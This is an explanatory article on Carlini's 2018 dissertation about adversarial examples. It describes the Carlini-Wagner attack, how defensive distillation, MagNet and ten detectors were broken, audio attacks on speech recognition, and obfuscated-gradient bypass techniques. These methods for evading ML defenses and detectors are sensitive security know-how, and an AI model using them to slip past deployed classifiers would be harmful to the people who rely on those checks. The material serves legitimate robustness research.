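# Nicholas Carlini's 2018 dissertation on breaking and designing neural network defenses

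## The attack method and the first defense it broke

Nicholas Carlini wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), at the University of California, Berkeley, with David Wagner as his advisor. The dissertation is about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them.

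The dissertation has two halves, evaluation and design, which are named in its title. In the evaluation half, Carlini develops a method for finding adversarial examples, now usually called the Carlini-Wagner attack, and uses it against a speech recognition system and 14 published defenses. In the design half, he builds a malware classifier and proves that one restricted kind of attack cannot fool it. Much of the evaluation half first appeared in papers he wrote with Wagner: *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the attack, *Adversarial Examples are Not Easily Detected* (2017) broke ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) applied the attack to speech recognition.

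### Classifiers, distortion and two kinds of evidence

A classifier assigns an input one class from a fixed list. An image is input as a list of numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with one number for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

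An image's gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, showing how quickly some quantity would rise if that pixel became a little brighter. Engineers train networks by gradient descent. They choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is, and repeatedly adjust the network's weights in the direction that lowers it. An attacker can use the same procedure but keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels instead.

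Distortion is the size of the change to an image, and Carlini measures it in three ways. L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. L2 distance is Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change by a little. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Changing only one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three. None of them matches human perception perfectly, and Carlini takes no position on which comes closest.

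The robustness of a network on an image can be defined as the distance from that image to the nearest adversarial example. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 2 shows that the robustness is at most 2, and a better attack may lower this upper bound. A proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance gives a lower bound, which no future attack can undercut. Proofs are much harder to get, and they often rest on so many assumptions that the guarantee is of little use. Attacks are therefore the practical tool for ruling out defenses. But a failed attack establishes neither bound, since the defense may be strong or the attack may be weak. Much of the dissertation is about telling these two cases apart.

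### How the attack works

The attack is targeted, meaning it must make the network output a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. It is also white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model, its parameters and any defense. Given an image x and a target label t, the attacker tries to find the closest valid image x′ that the network labels t.

Gradient descent cannot handle this task as it stands, because "the network labels it t" is either true or false and has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a penalty f that falls to zero or below exactly when the attack has succeeded, and minimized the sum

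‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where the first term is the squared L2 distortion and c is a positive constant that sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty, written in terms of the logits Z, is

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ , −κ )

The penalty is the largest logit among the classes other than the target, minus the target's logit, with a floor of −κ. Suppose the image shows a 7, the attacker wants it classified as a 1, and the logits are 12 for the 7, 5 for the 1 and less for everything else. With κ = 0, the penalty is 12 − 5 = 7. It shrinks as the two logits approach each other and reaches zero when they are equal. After that, only the distortion term affects the search, which then makes the change to the image smaller instead of making the 1 more convincing. With κ = 20, the penalty keeps falling until the logit for the 1 leads by 20, which produces a high-confidence adversarial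 example but requires more distortion.

Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them back into range after every step interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss creates flat spots, where a pixel has drifted far out of range and the gradient gives no hint that it should come back. The attack avoids both problems by a change of variables. It searches over a new quantity w and sets

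x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel, and the optimizer can roam freely.

The remaining choice is the value of c. If c is too small, the distortion term dominates and the image hardly changes; if it is too large, the search reaches the target label quickly but changes the image more than it needs to. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but with needless distortion. The best choice is usually the smallest c that still works, which the attack looks for by binary search. The tests that compared versions of the attack tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent at each value. The full attack can also start from several random points near the original image to lower the risk of getting stuck. Finally,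 it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels that a real image file allows, a step most earlier work had skipped. The attack's changes are small enough for rounding to undo them, so a further search repairs the result where necessary.

Gradient descent works poorly with the other two distances, L0 and L-infinity, so the attack handles them indirectly. For L0, it runs the L2 version, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer succeed by changing the remaining pixels. For L-infinity, it penalizes every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold and repeatedly lowers the threshold by 10%.

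The attack method is simple, which was unusual at the time. Carlini later recalled that the trend was towards bespoke attacks built on clever heuristics, which worked against undefended networks but were very hard to adapt to test a defense. The paper won the Distinguished Student Paper Award at the 2017 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

### Why the choice of loss matters

The penalty on the logits was one of seven candidates. Carlini tested all seven on 1,000 MNIST images, with three ways of keeping pixels in range, and found roughly a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. He found that cross-entropy, the usual choice for training and in earlier attacks, performed worst.

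In the detailed results, cross-entropy was a poor choice but still worked. With the change of variables and a random target label, it succeeded every time, at a mean L2 distortion of 4.35, about 25% higher than the logit penalty's 3.47. Three candidates that used the softmax probabilities more directly did far worse, succeeding on only 44% to 55% of images. Their mean distortions look respectable only because the averages leave out every image on which they failed.

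The explanation lies in scale. Move in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, and the target's logit rises almost linearly. The target's probability does not. It follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat at the start and steep near the end. Carlini measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, at the original image, and about one half at the adversarial example. To get the search moving at all, c must be around a million. A few steps later the slope has grown enormously, the same c makes the penalty drown out the distortion term, and the search lunges at the target label without regard to distance. No single value of c suits both ends of the path. A penalty on the logits has a fairly even slope throughout, so one value will do. (Carlini applies the argument to cross-entropy as well. It seems to fit less well there, since the logarithm in cross-entropy undoes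 much of the flattening, and this may be why cross-entropy never failed outright.)

### Results against earlier attacks

The main comparison uses MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (large photographs in 1,000 classes). The other attacks were the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of equal size in every pixel; its iterative version, which takes many small steps; JSMA, a greedy method that changes a few pixels by a lot; and Deepfool, which treats the network as if it were linear. The table gives the mean distortion for a randomly chosen target label, and the success rate where it was below 100%.

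| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 (pixels) | JSMA, using logits | 56 | 58 | could not run |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

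Deepfool cannot target a chosen label, so the fair comparison is with the new attack's results on the easiest target for each image. The new attack needed an L2 distortion of 1.36 on MNIST, against Deepfool's 2.11, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85. JSMA has no ImageNet result because it searches over pairs of pixels, and a large image has too many pairs to search.

The new attack never failed on any dataset. It needed much less distortion than earlier attacks under L0 and L2, but only slightly less under L-infinity, where the iterative gradient sign method did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target (0.0078 against 0.0092). Carlini writes that on ImageNet, flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any desired label. The average distortion supports this for the easiest label, at 0.004, or one step on the 256-level scale. A random label took about one and a half steps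 and the least likely label about two and a half, which is still far too little to see. The L2 and L-infinity attacks usually took 10 to 100 times longer than earlier ones, but never more than a few minutes per image.

### Defensive distillation

The first defense tested against the attack also had the best reputation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) observed that attackers exploit large gradients, so they looked for a way to train networks with small ones. They adapted distillation, a technique for compressing a large network into a smaller one, but kept both networks the same size. Their method has four steps.

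1. Train a first network, the teacher, with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Put the second network to use with the temperature set back to 1.

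On MNIST, JSMA's reported success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to about 25% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 87.89% without distillation to 5.11% at T = 100. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, added that the fast gradient sign method's success rate also dropped, from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

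Papernot and colleagues supported the method with a derivation showing that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients. But training does not keep the logits fixed. A network whose logits will be divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, because smaller ones would give less confident answers after the division. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this by adding up the absolute values of the logits. The mean total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

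Returning the temperature to 1 after training can reduce the gradient to zero. Suppose three classes have logits of 5, 2 and 1. An ordinary softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A network trained at temperature 100 needs logits of 500, 200 and 100 to produce the same probabilities. At temperature 1, those logits are no longer divided by 100, so the second class gets a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the first class gets exactly 1. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities therefore fails, although the boundary between the classes may be as close as ever. Researchers later named this kind of failure obfuscated gradients.

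Dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient is a simple fix for the attack. With that change and two smaller ones to JSMA, Carlini and Wagner reached 96.4% success on distilled MNIST networks, changing about 36 pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that distillation gave little if any protection. The same division does not make the fast gradient sign method work on distilled networks, and Carlini says he cannot explain why.

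The full attack works without modification because it uses the logits instead of the saturated softmax. Against networks distilled at T = 100, it succeeded on every image, for all three distances and on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is a fair comparison with the original 0.45% success rate, even though Papernot and colleagues stopped their attack after 112 changed pixels and Carlini set no limit, because on MNIST the new L0 attack changed only 19 pixels on average, and 36 for the hardest target. Distillation raised the mean L2 distortion for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distortion nearly doubled, but it is still less than that of changing one greyscale pixel from black to white.

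Carlini then repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the mean distortion the L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). The original measurements were sound, but they reflected a weakness in JSMA rather than the robustness of the network.

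A second break did not use the defended network's gradients. It relied on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Carlini first trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one, and tried the resulting examples on the other. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the share that transferred climbed steadily to almost 100%. When the second model was a distilled network, the examples still transferred, but reaching that level took κ = 40. As long as examples transfer, any defense that only hides its gradients gains very little, because an attacker can create examples on an easier model and use them against the defended one. The attack later broke thirteen more defenses.

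### Speech recognition

Images might have been a special case, so Carlini also attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. The best earlier targeted attack could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini tested his attack on 100 recordings, with ten randomly chosen target phrases for each, and it produced the exact target transcription every time. The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the gap between a quiet room and a person talking in it. The attack could also make the system transcribe speech from classical music, with louder noise that was 20 decibels quieter than the music, or transcribe nothing when someone was speaking. Two large limits were that the attack was white-box and that it worked only when the audio file went straight into the system. The examples lost their effect when they were played through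 a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) later hid the noise beneath sounds that mask it to the human ear, still with 100% success. They also made examples that survived simulated room distortions, a step towards attacks over the air.

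## Thirteen more broken defenses and the recommendations drawn from them

Three of the thirteen defenses Carlini broke after defensive distillation try to make the network classify adversarial examples correctly, by cleaning the image first or by changing the training. The other ten only try to detect adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. Researchers had turned to detection because correct classification was proving difficult.

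### Cleaning the image or changing the training

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) assumes that natural images occupy a small region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie outside it. The defense uses auto-encoders, networks trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. An auto-encoder trained only on natural images reconstructs them well and other images badly. MagNet first rejects any image that differs too much from its reconstruction. For each remaining image, it gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original, which should remove small adversarial changes.

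On MNIST, MagNet handled more than 99% of adversarial examples correctly for nine of ten attacks, none of which took the defense into account. Meng conceded that an attacker who knew everything would win, and claimed protection only against one who did not know the auto-encoders' parameters. To keep these unpredictable, the defender trains several auto-encoders and picks one at random. In a CIFAR-10 test with eight auto-encoders, each attack targeted only one of them. Accuracy was near zero when MagNet picked that one and above 90% when it picked another, for an average of about 81%.

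An attacker can aim at many auto-encoders at once. Carlini trained 32 of his own and searched for images that minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ f(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The first term is the distortion, as before. The second applies the attack's usual penalty f to the output of every substitute reconstructor Rⱼ, and the third adds a penalty whenever a substitute detector's score Dⱼ exceeds its alarm threshold τⱼ. He made his detectors stricter than the real ones, so that images that got past his would have some margin against the real ones. The resulting images fooled the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Lu, Chen and colleagues later showed in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) that even an attacker unaware of MagNet could bypass it by minimizing the sum of all pixel changes (L1 distance) instead of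 L2 distance.

The other two defenses needed no special attack. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat added random noise to the training images and capped the output of each unit in the network at 1. APE-GAN, by Shen and colleagues (2017), cleans images with a network trained to undo fast gradient sign attacks. Carlini treated the cleaning network as part of the classifier and attacked the two together. On average, the cleaned images were about a third further from the originals than the adversarial examples were.

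| Defense | Dataset | Mean L2 distortion without defense | With defense | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 99% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 100% |
| "Efficient Defenses" | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.58 | 100% |
| "Efficient Defenses" | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner (2017) remarked in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that three quite different defenses all raised the distortion by about 30%. This is a loose average, since the increases in the table range from 6% to 67%.

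### A three-step test for detectors

The ten detection methods come from the first seven papers to propose any. Carlini tested them against three attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

1. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the undefended network. Any useful detector should catch these examples.
2. The white-box attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and searches for images that fool the classifier and the detector together.
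3. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a substitute on different data, attacks the substitute, and relies on transferability.

The third step is informative only if the detector passes the first and fails the second. An attacker who can win without knowing about the detector doesn't need partial knowledge, and partial knowledge won't be enough if full knowledge isn't. All the attacks were targeted, which is harder for the attacker than causing any wrong label.

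### Detector networks

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) adds adversarial examples to the training data under a label of their own, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives them their correct labels. On MNIST, the network has eleven classes, ten for the digits and one for adversarial examples. When Carlini trained such a network on examples from his own attack, it detected 98.5% of new examples made by an attacker unaware of the defense, and it classified half of the rest correctly.

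The white-box attack succeeded every time. A network with eleven classes is still a classifier, so the attack can run on it unchanged, targeting one of the ten digits. The mean distortion rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker with limited knowledge could make examples on a substitute network that succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than the same attack needed on undefended networks. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote acknowledging that optimization-based attacks defeat their method but require more computation.

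Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier alone and trained a separate detector. Its output D(x) is positive if the image looks adversarial and negative if it looks natural. It caught 98% of the unaware attacks. A white-box attacker now has two networks to fool, so Carlini merged them into a single function G with eleven scores. The first ten are the classifier's logits, Z₁ to Z₁₀. The eleventh is

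G₁₁(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max{Zᵢ(x)}

Suppose the largest logit is 12. If D(x) is 0.5, the eleventh score is 18, the highest, so G labels the image adversarial. If D(x) is −0.5, the eleventh score is only 6, so G outputs the digit whose logit is 12. As long as the largest logit is positive, G can output the attacker's target label only if the classifier chooses that label and the detector doesn't flag the image. Carlini ran the attack on G as if it were an ordinary network. It succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31.

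Many other functions would combine the two networks correctly, but most would be hard to attack. Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the eleventh score on roughly the same scale as the other ten, so a single value of c works throughout the search.

### Principal components and the blank borders of MNIST

Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. The early components capture most of the differences between images, and the last ones hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the late components. Their detector separated adversarial from natural MNIST images perfectly. They also tried to evade it by constraining their attack to produce typical late components, but could not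 create a single adversarial digit.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST and looked for its cause. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mainly of these border pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack brightens some border pixels very slightly because nothing penalizes this. The detector was therefore relying on a quirk of the dataset, which an attacker can avoid by not changing the border pixels.

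On CIFAR-10, where objects can extend to the edge, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported good detection there too, with scores of 93% to 100%, where guessing would score 50%. The strength of the attacks may explain the disagreement. Hendrycks and Gimpel's fast gradient sign attack changed each pixel value by about 10 out of 255, an L2 distortion of roughly 2, which is several times what the Carlini-Wagner attack needs on CIFAR-10.

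The white-box test used a stricter version of the same idea. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2017) trained a classifier that uses only the early components. Keeping 25 components made their network nearly three times as robust as keeping all 784. But theirs was a simple fully connected network, and an undefended convolutional network, the standard type for images, was both more accurate and more robust. When Carlini used a convolutional network throughout, discarding the late components gave no benefit. Adversarial examples made against such a classifier change only the early components, so they also get past Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

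### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, looked inside the network instead of at the pixels. Let φ(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer for image x. If the network labels x as a cat, the detector compares φ(x) with φ(s) for every training image s of a cat, and averages the similarities:

KDE(x) = average over s of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

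where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A low average means that x is unlike the training images of its supposed class, so the detector flags it.

The density estimate caught attacks made without knowledge of the defense on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density, meaning they scored as more natural, than the images they came from. Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the density fell in 92.4% of cases. They had used the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes a few pixels a lot, at a mean L2 distortion of 2.70. Carlini used the L2 version, which makes much smaller changes.

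The attack on the MNIST detector needed an extra penalty, which dropped to zero once the image scored as more natural than half of the training images. It first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the detector accepted it. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with the same distortion.

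### Dropout

Feinman and colleagues' second detector uses dropout, which switches off random units in a network, normally only during training. The detector keeps dropout on after training, runs each image through the network many times (30 in Carlini's tests), and measures how much the output probabilities vary. They should vary little for a natural image, but may vary more for an adversarial example because it may depend on particular units. When the attacker didn't know about the detector, it caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

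Carlini's first white-box attack merged the classifier and the detector into one function, as he had done with Gong's. The detector still caught 60% of the examples. The attack mostly failed because the detector computes the variation from probabilities, not logits, so again no single value of c works for the whole search. An evaluator who stopped there could have wrongly concluded that the defense worked.

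The second attack ignored the variation score. Carlini sampled many versions of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and averaged the usual logit penalty over all of them. If every sampled version gives the target label, a new random version will probably give it too, and the variation will be low. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it raised the mean distortion from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10.

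The attacker does not know which units dropout will turn off when the defender runs the network, so the adversarial example has to work on networks the attacker has never seen. This is almost the same as making an example that transfers between models. Accordingly, 90% of the MNIST examples also fooled a separately trained model, and 15% more distortion raised this to 98%. Carlini considered dropout the only one of the ten defenses that was "not completely broken".

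### The other four detectors

The table covers the remaining methods. Metzen and colleagues (2017) proposed the first, Li and Li (2016) the second and fourth, and Grosse and colleagues the third. The attacks on the second and third stopped at the first step because those detectors had already failed.

| Method | Result against an unaware attacker | Result against a white-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
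| A detector network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81%, but wrongly flagged 28% of natural images | Broken with 34% more distortion on CIFAR-10 |
| A chain of simple classifiers applied to the principal components of the inner layers | The first classifier caught 62% on MNIST and wrongly flagged 37% of natural images | Not needed |
| A statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same source | Found no difference with 100 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
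| Blurring, by averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels | Undid 80% of low-confidence examples | Broken with no extra distortion |

Carlini and Wagner report that six of the ten methods were significantly less effective than believed, even against an attacker who did not know they were in use.

### What raised the attacker's cost

Only dropout and kernel density greatly increased the distortion the attack needed. On MNIST, they raised the mean distortion by about 80%, enough that the changes were becoming visible. On CIFAR-10, kernel density did not work at all and dropout helped most, but the adversarial examples still looked the same as the originals. The detector networks increased the distortion by between almost nothing and 34%.

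Distortion is an imperfect measure of what people notice. L2 distances on the two datasets are not directly comparable, and Carlini judged visibility from sample images. The tests also covered only small images, although Li and Li had designed their chain of classifiers for ImageNet. Feinman and colleagues had combined their two signals in one detector, but Carlini attacked each signal separately. The combination might have been harder to evade than either signal alone.

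### Observations and recommendations

Carlini drew four general observations from the ten cases. Randomness can raise the distortion an attacker needs, as dropout did, and he thought it the most promising direction for future work. Properties of MNIST may not hold on CIFAR-10, as kernel density showed. Adding a second neural network as a detector is the least effective approach, because an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two. Detectors that work directly on pixel values can stop weak attacks on MNIST, but they are too simple because the useful information in an image lies in more complex features, which is why people use neural networks.

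He also made five recommendations for researchers who propose a defense. He admitted that many might seem obvious, but most of the papers he examined followed none of them.

1. Test against the strongest known attacks. Metzen's detector caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, but did far worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The fast gradient sign method was a poor benchmark in any case, since its inventors meant it to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to find the best adversarial examples.
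2. Show that white-box attacks fail. Grosse's detector looked excellent until the attacker knew about it. The attack has to be a serious attempt on the whole defense, since the first white-box attack on dropout failed only because its loss was badly chosen.
3. Report the true positive rate (the share of adversarial examples caught) and the false positive rate (the share of natural images wrongly flagged). An accuracy of 60% could come from a useful detector that never flags a natural image, or from a useless one that flags most of them. Li and Li's full chain of classifiers wrongly rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Carlini suggested giving at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.
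4. Test on more than MNIST. The principal component detector worked there because of blank borders. Carlini thought CIFAR-10 adequate for the time being, but expected that better defenses would need harder datasets such as ImageNet.
5. Release the source code. Seven of the ten methods had no public code, even after Carlini asked for it, so he had to rebuild them from their descriptions. This weakens some of his own results. Metzen's detector, for example, was very sensitive to its training settings, and the original may have performed better than his copy.

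## Why defenses seemed robust, and what held up

By early 2018, testing new defenses against strong iterative attacks had become standard, and several defenses appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) investigated why. Carlini's dissertation cites this companion study but does not include it as a chapter. Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and tested the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof.

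Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, which give gradient-based attacks no useful direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. The remedy is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which traces the slopes from the output back to the pixels. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in. Many defenses clean an image x with a function g that changes it only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest stand-in for g is then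 a function that does nothing, and the attacker can take the gradient of the classifier f at the cleaned image:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is slightly off, but over many steps the search still succeeds. Using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes works much worse or not at all.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomly change the image or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may not suit the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Carlini had beaten the dropout detector in much the same way.

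Defenses that run a network in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input, cause vanishing or exploding gradients. The loop is equivalent to one extremely deep network, so the slopes shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously as they multiply. Defensive distillation was an earlier case of vanishing gradients, but there the cause was a saturated softmax. An attacker can get around the loop by reparameterization, which means writing the image as x = h(z) and searching over z instead of x. The attacker chooses h so that the defense g leaves every such image unchanged. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can compute gradients without going through the loop.

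### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to make networks behave less linearly, because one leading theory was that linearity causes adversarial examples. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of l digits, and digit k is 1 if the pixel is brighter than k/l. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient descent cannot start.

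Buckman and colleagues therefore wrote their own attack for encoded images. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 0.031 (8 steps on the 256-level scale), the encoded network kept 50% accuracy against this attack. Adversarial training with the same attack raised its accuracy to 80%.

One of their results should have been a warning. When they made adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred them to the defended network, its accuracy fell to 67%. An attacker who knows the whole defense should do at least as well as one who transfers examples from another network, so the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

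Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding on the backward pass with

min( max( x − k/l , 0 ), 1 )

For the pixel of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The first six values rise as the pixel gets brighter, so the attack has a gradient to follow. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% with it. With adversarial training alone, accuracy under attack was 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training against a weak attack, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

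### The nine defenses

The table shows each defense's accuracy under the new attacks, without any adversarial training its designers had added. The perturbation limit was 0.031 in L-infinity distance, except for cascade adversarial training (0.015) and for input transformations and Defense-GAN, which had L2 limits.

| Defense | How it works | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
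| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it, for example from patches of clean images | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual distances to neighbouring images inside the network | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random, mostly weakly active ones | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
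| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the image and adds a border at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator network can produce | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
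| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier network to the training data | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The designers of random resizing tested it with an attack on a small set of fixed random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues brought accuracy to zero by averaging the gradients over random draws, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

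Defense-GAN held up in part because it does not work as intended. Athalye and colleagues first searched for adversarial examples among the images its generator can produce. They found one every time, at about 1.4 times the distortion needed to fool an undefended network. A perfect version of the defense would leave these images unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them. The actual defense uses gradient descent to look for the closest generated image, and because this search is imprecise, it often replaces the adversarial example with a harmless image. A second attack, which used an approximation of the defense on the backward pass, succeeded only 45% of the time.

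From these cases, Athalye and colleagues drew five signs that a defense is hiding its gradients.

1. Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
2. Black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradients, do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on distortion still fail on some images. This should be impossible, since an attacker could replace the image entirely.
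4. Random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none.
5. Allowing more distortion does not make the attack more successful.

They warned that the list may not catch every case. They also qualified some of their results. The researchers behind local intrinsic dimensionality told them it was meant as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Rebuilding images from clean patches might be a better defense against an attacker who does not know exactly how the defender rebuilds them.

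### A correction, and the hopes for randomness

One of the breaks rested on a mistake. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon, who had helped design the defense, and Carlini (2020) reported that Carlini's copy of it was weaker than the original. The original averages the network's output over many random runs, but the copy used a single run. To get the expected accuracy on ordinary images, Carlini had to make the copy keep more units than the designers recommended, which reduced the randomness.

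Against the correct version, the published attack reached the target label on fewer than half of the images, even after 10,000 steps. But examples made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which is the second warning sign. Dhillon and Carlini then pruned on the forward pass but not on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The original conclusion is therefore still correct, although the original evidence doesn't support it. They found the error only because the code for both papers was public.

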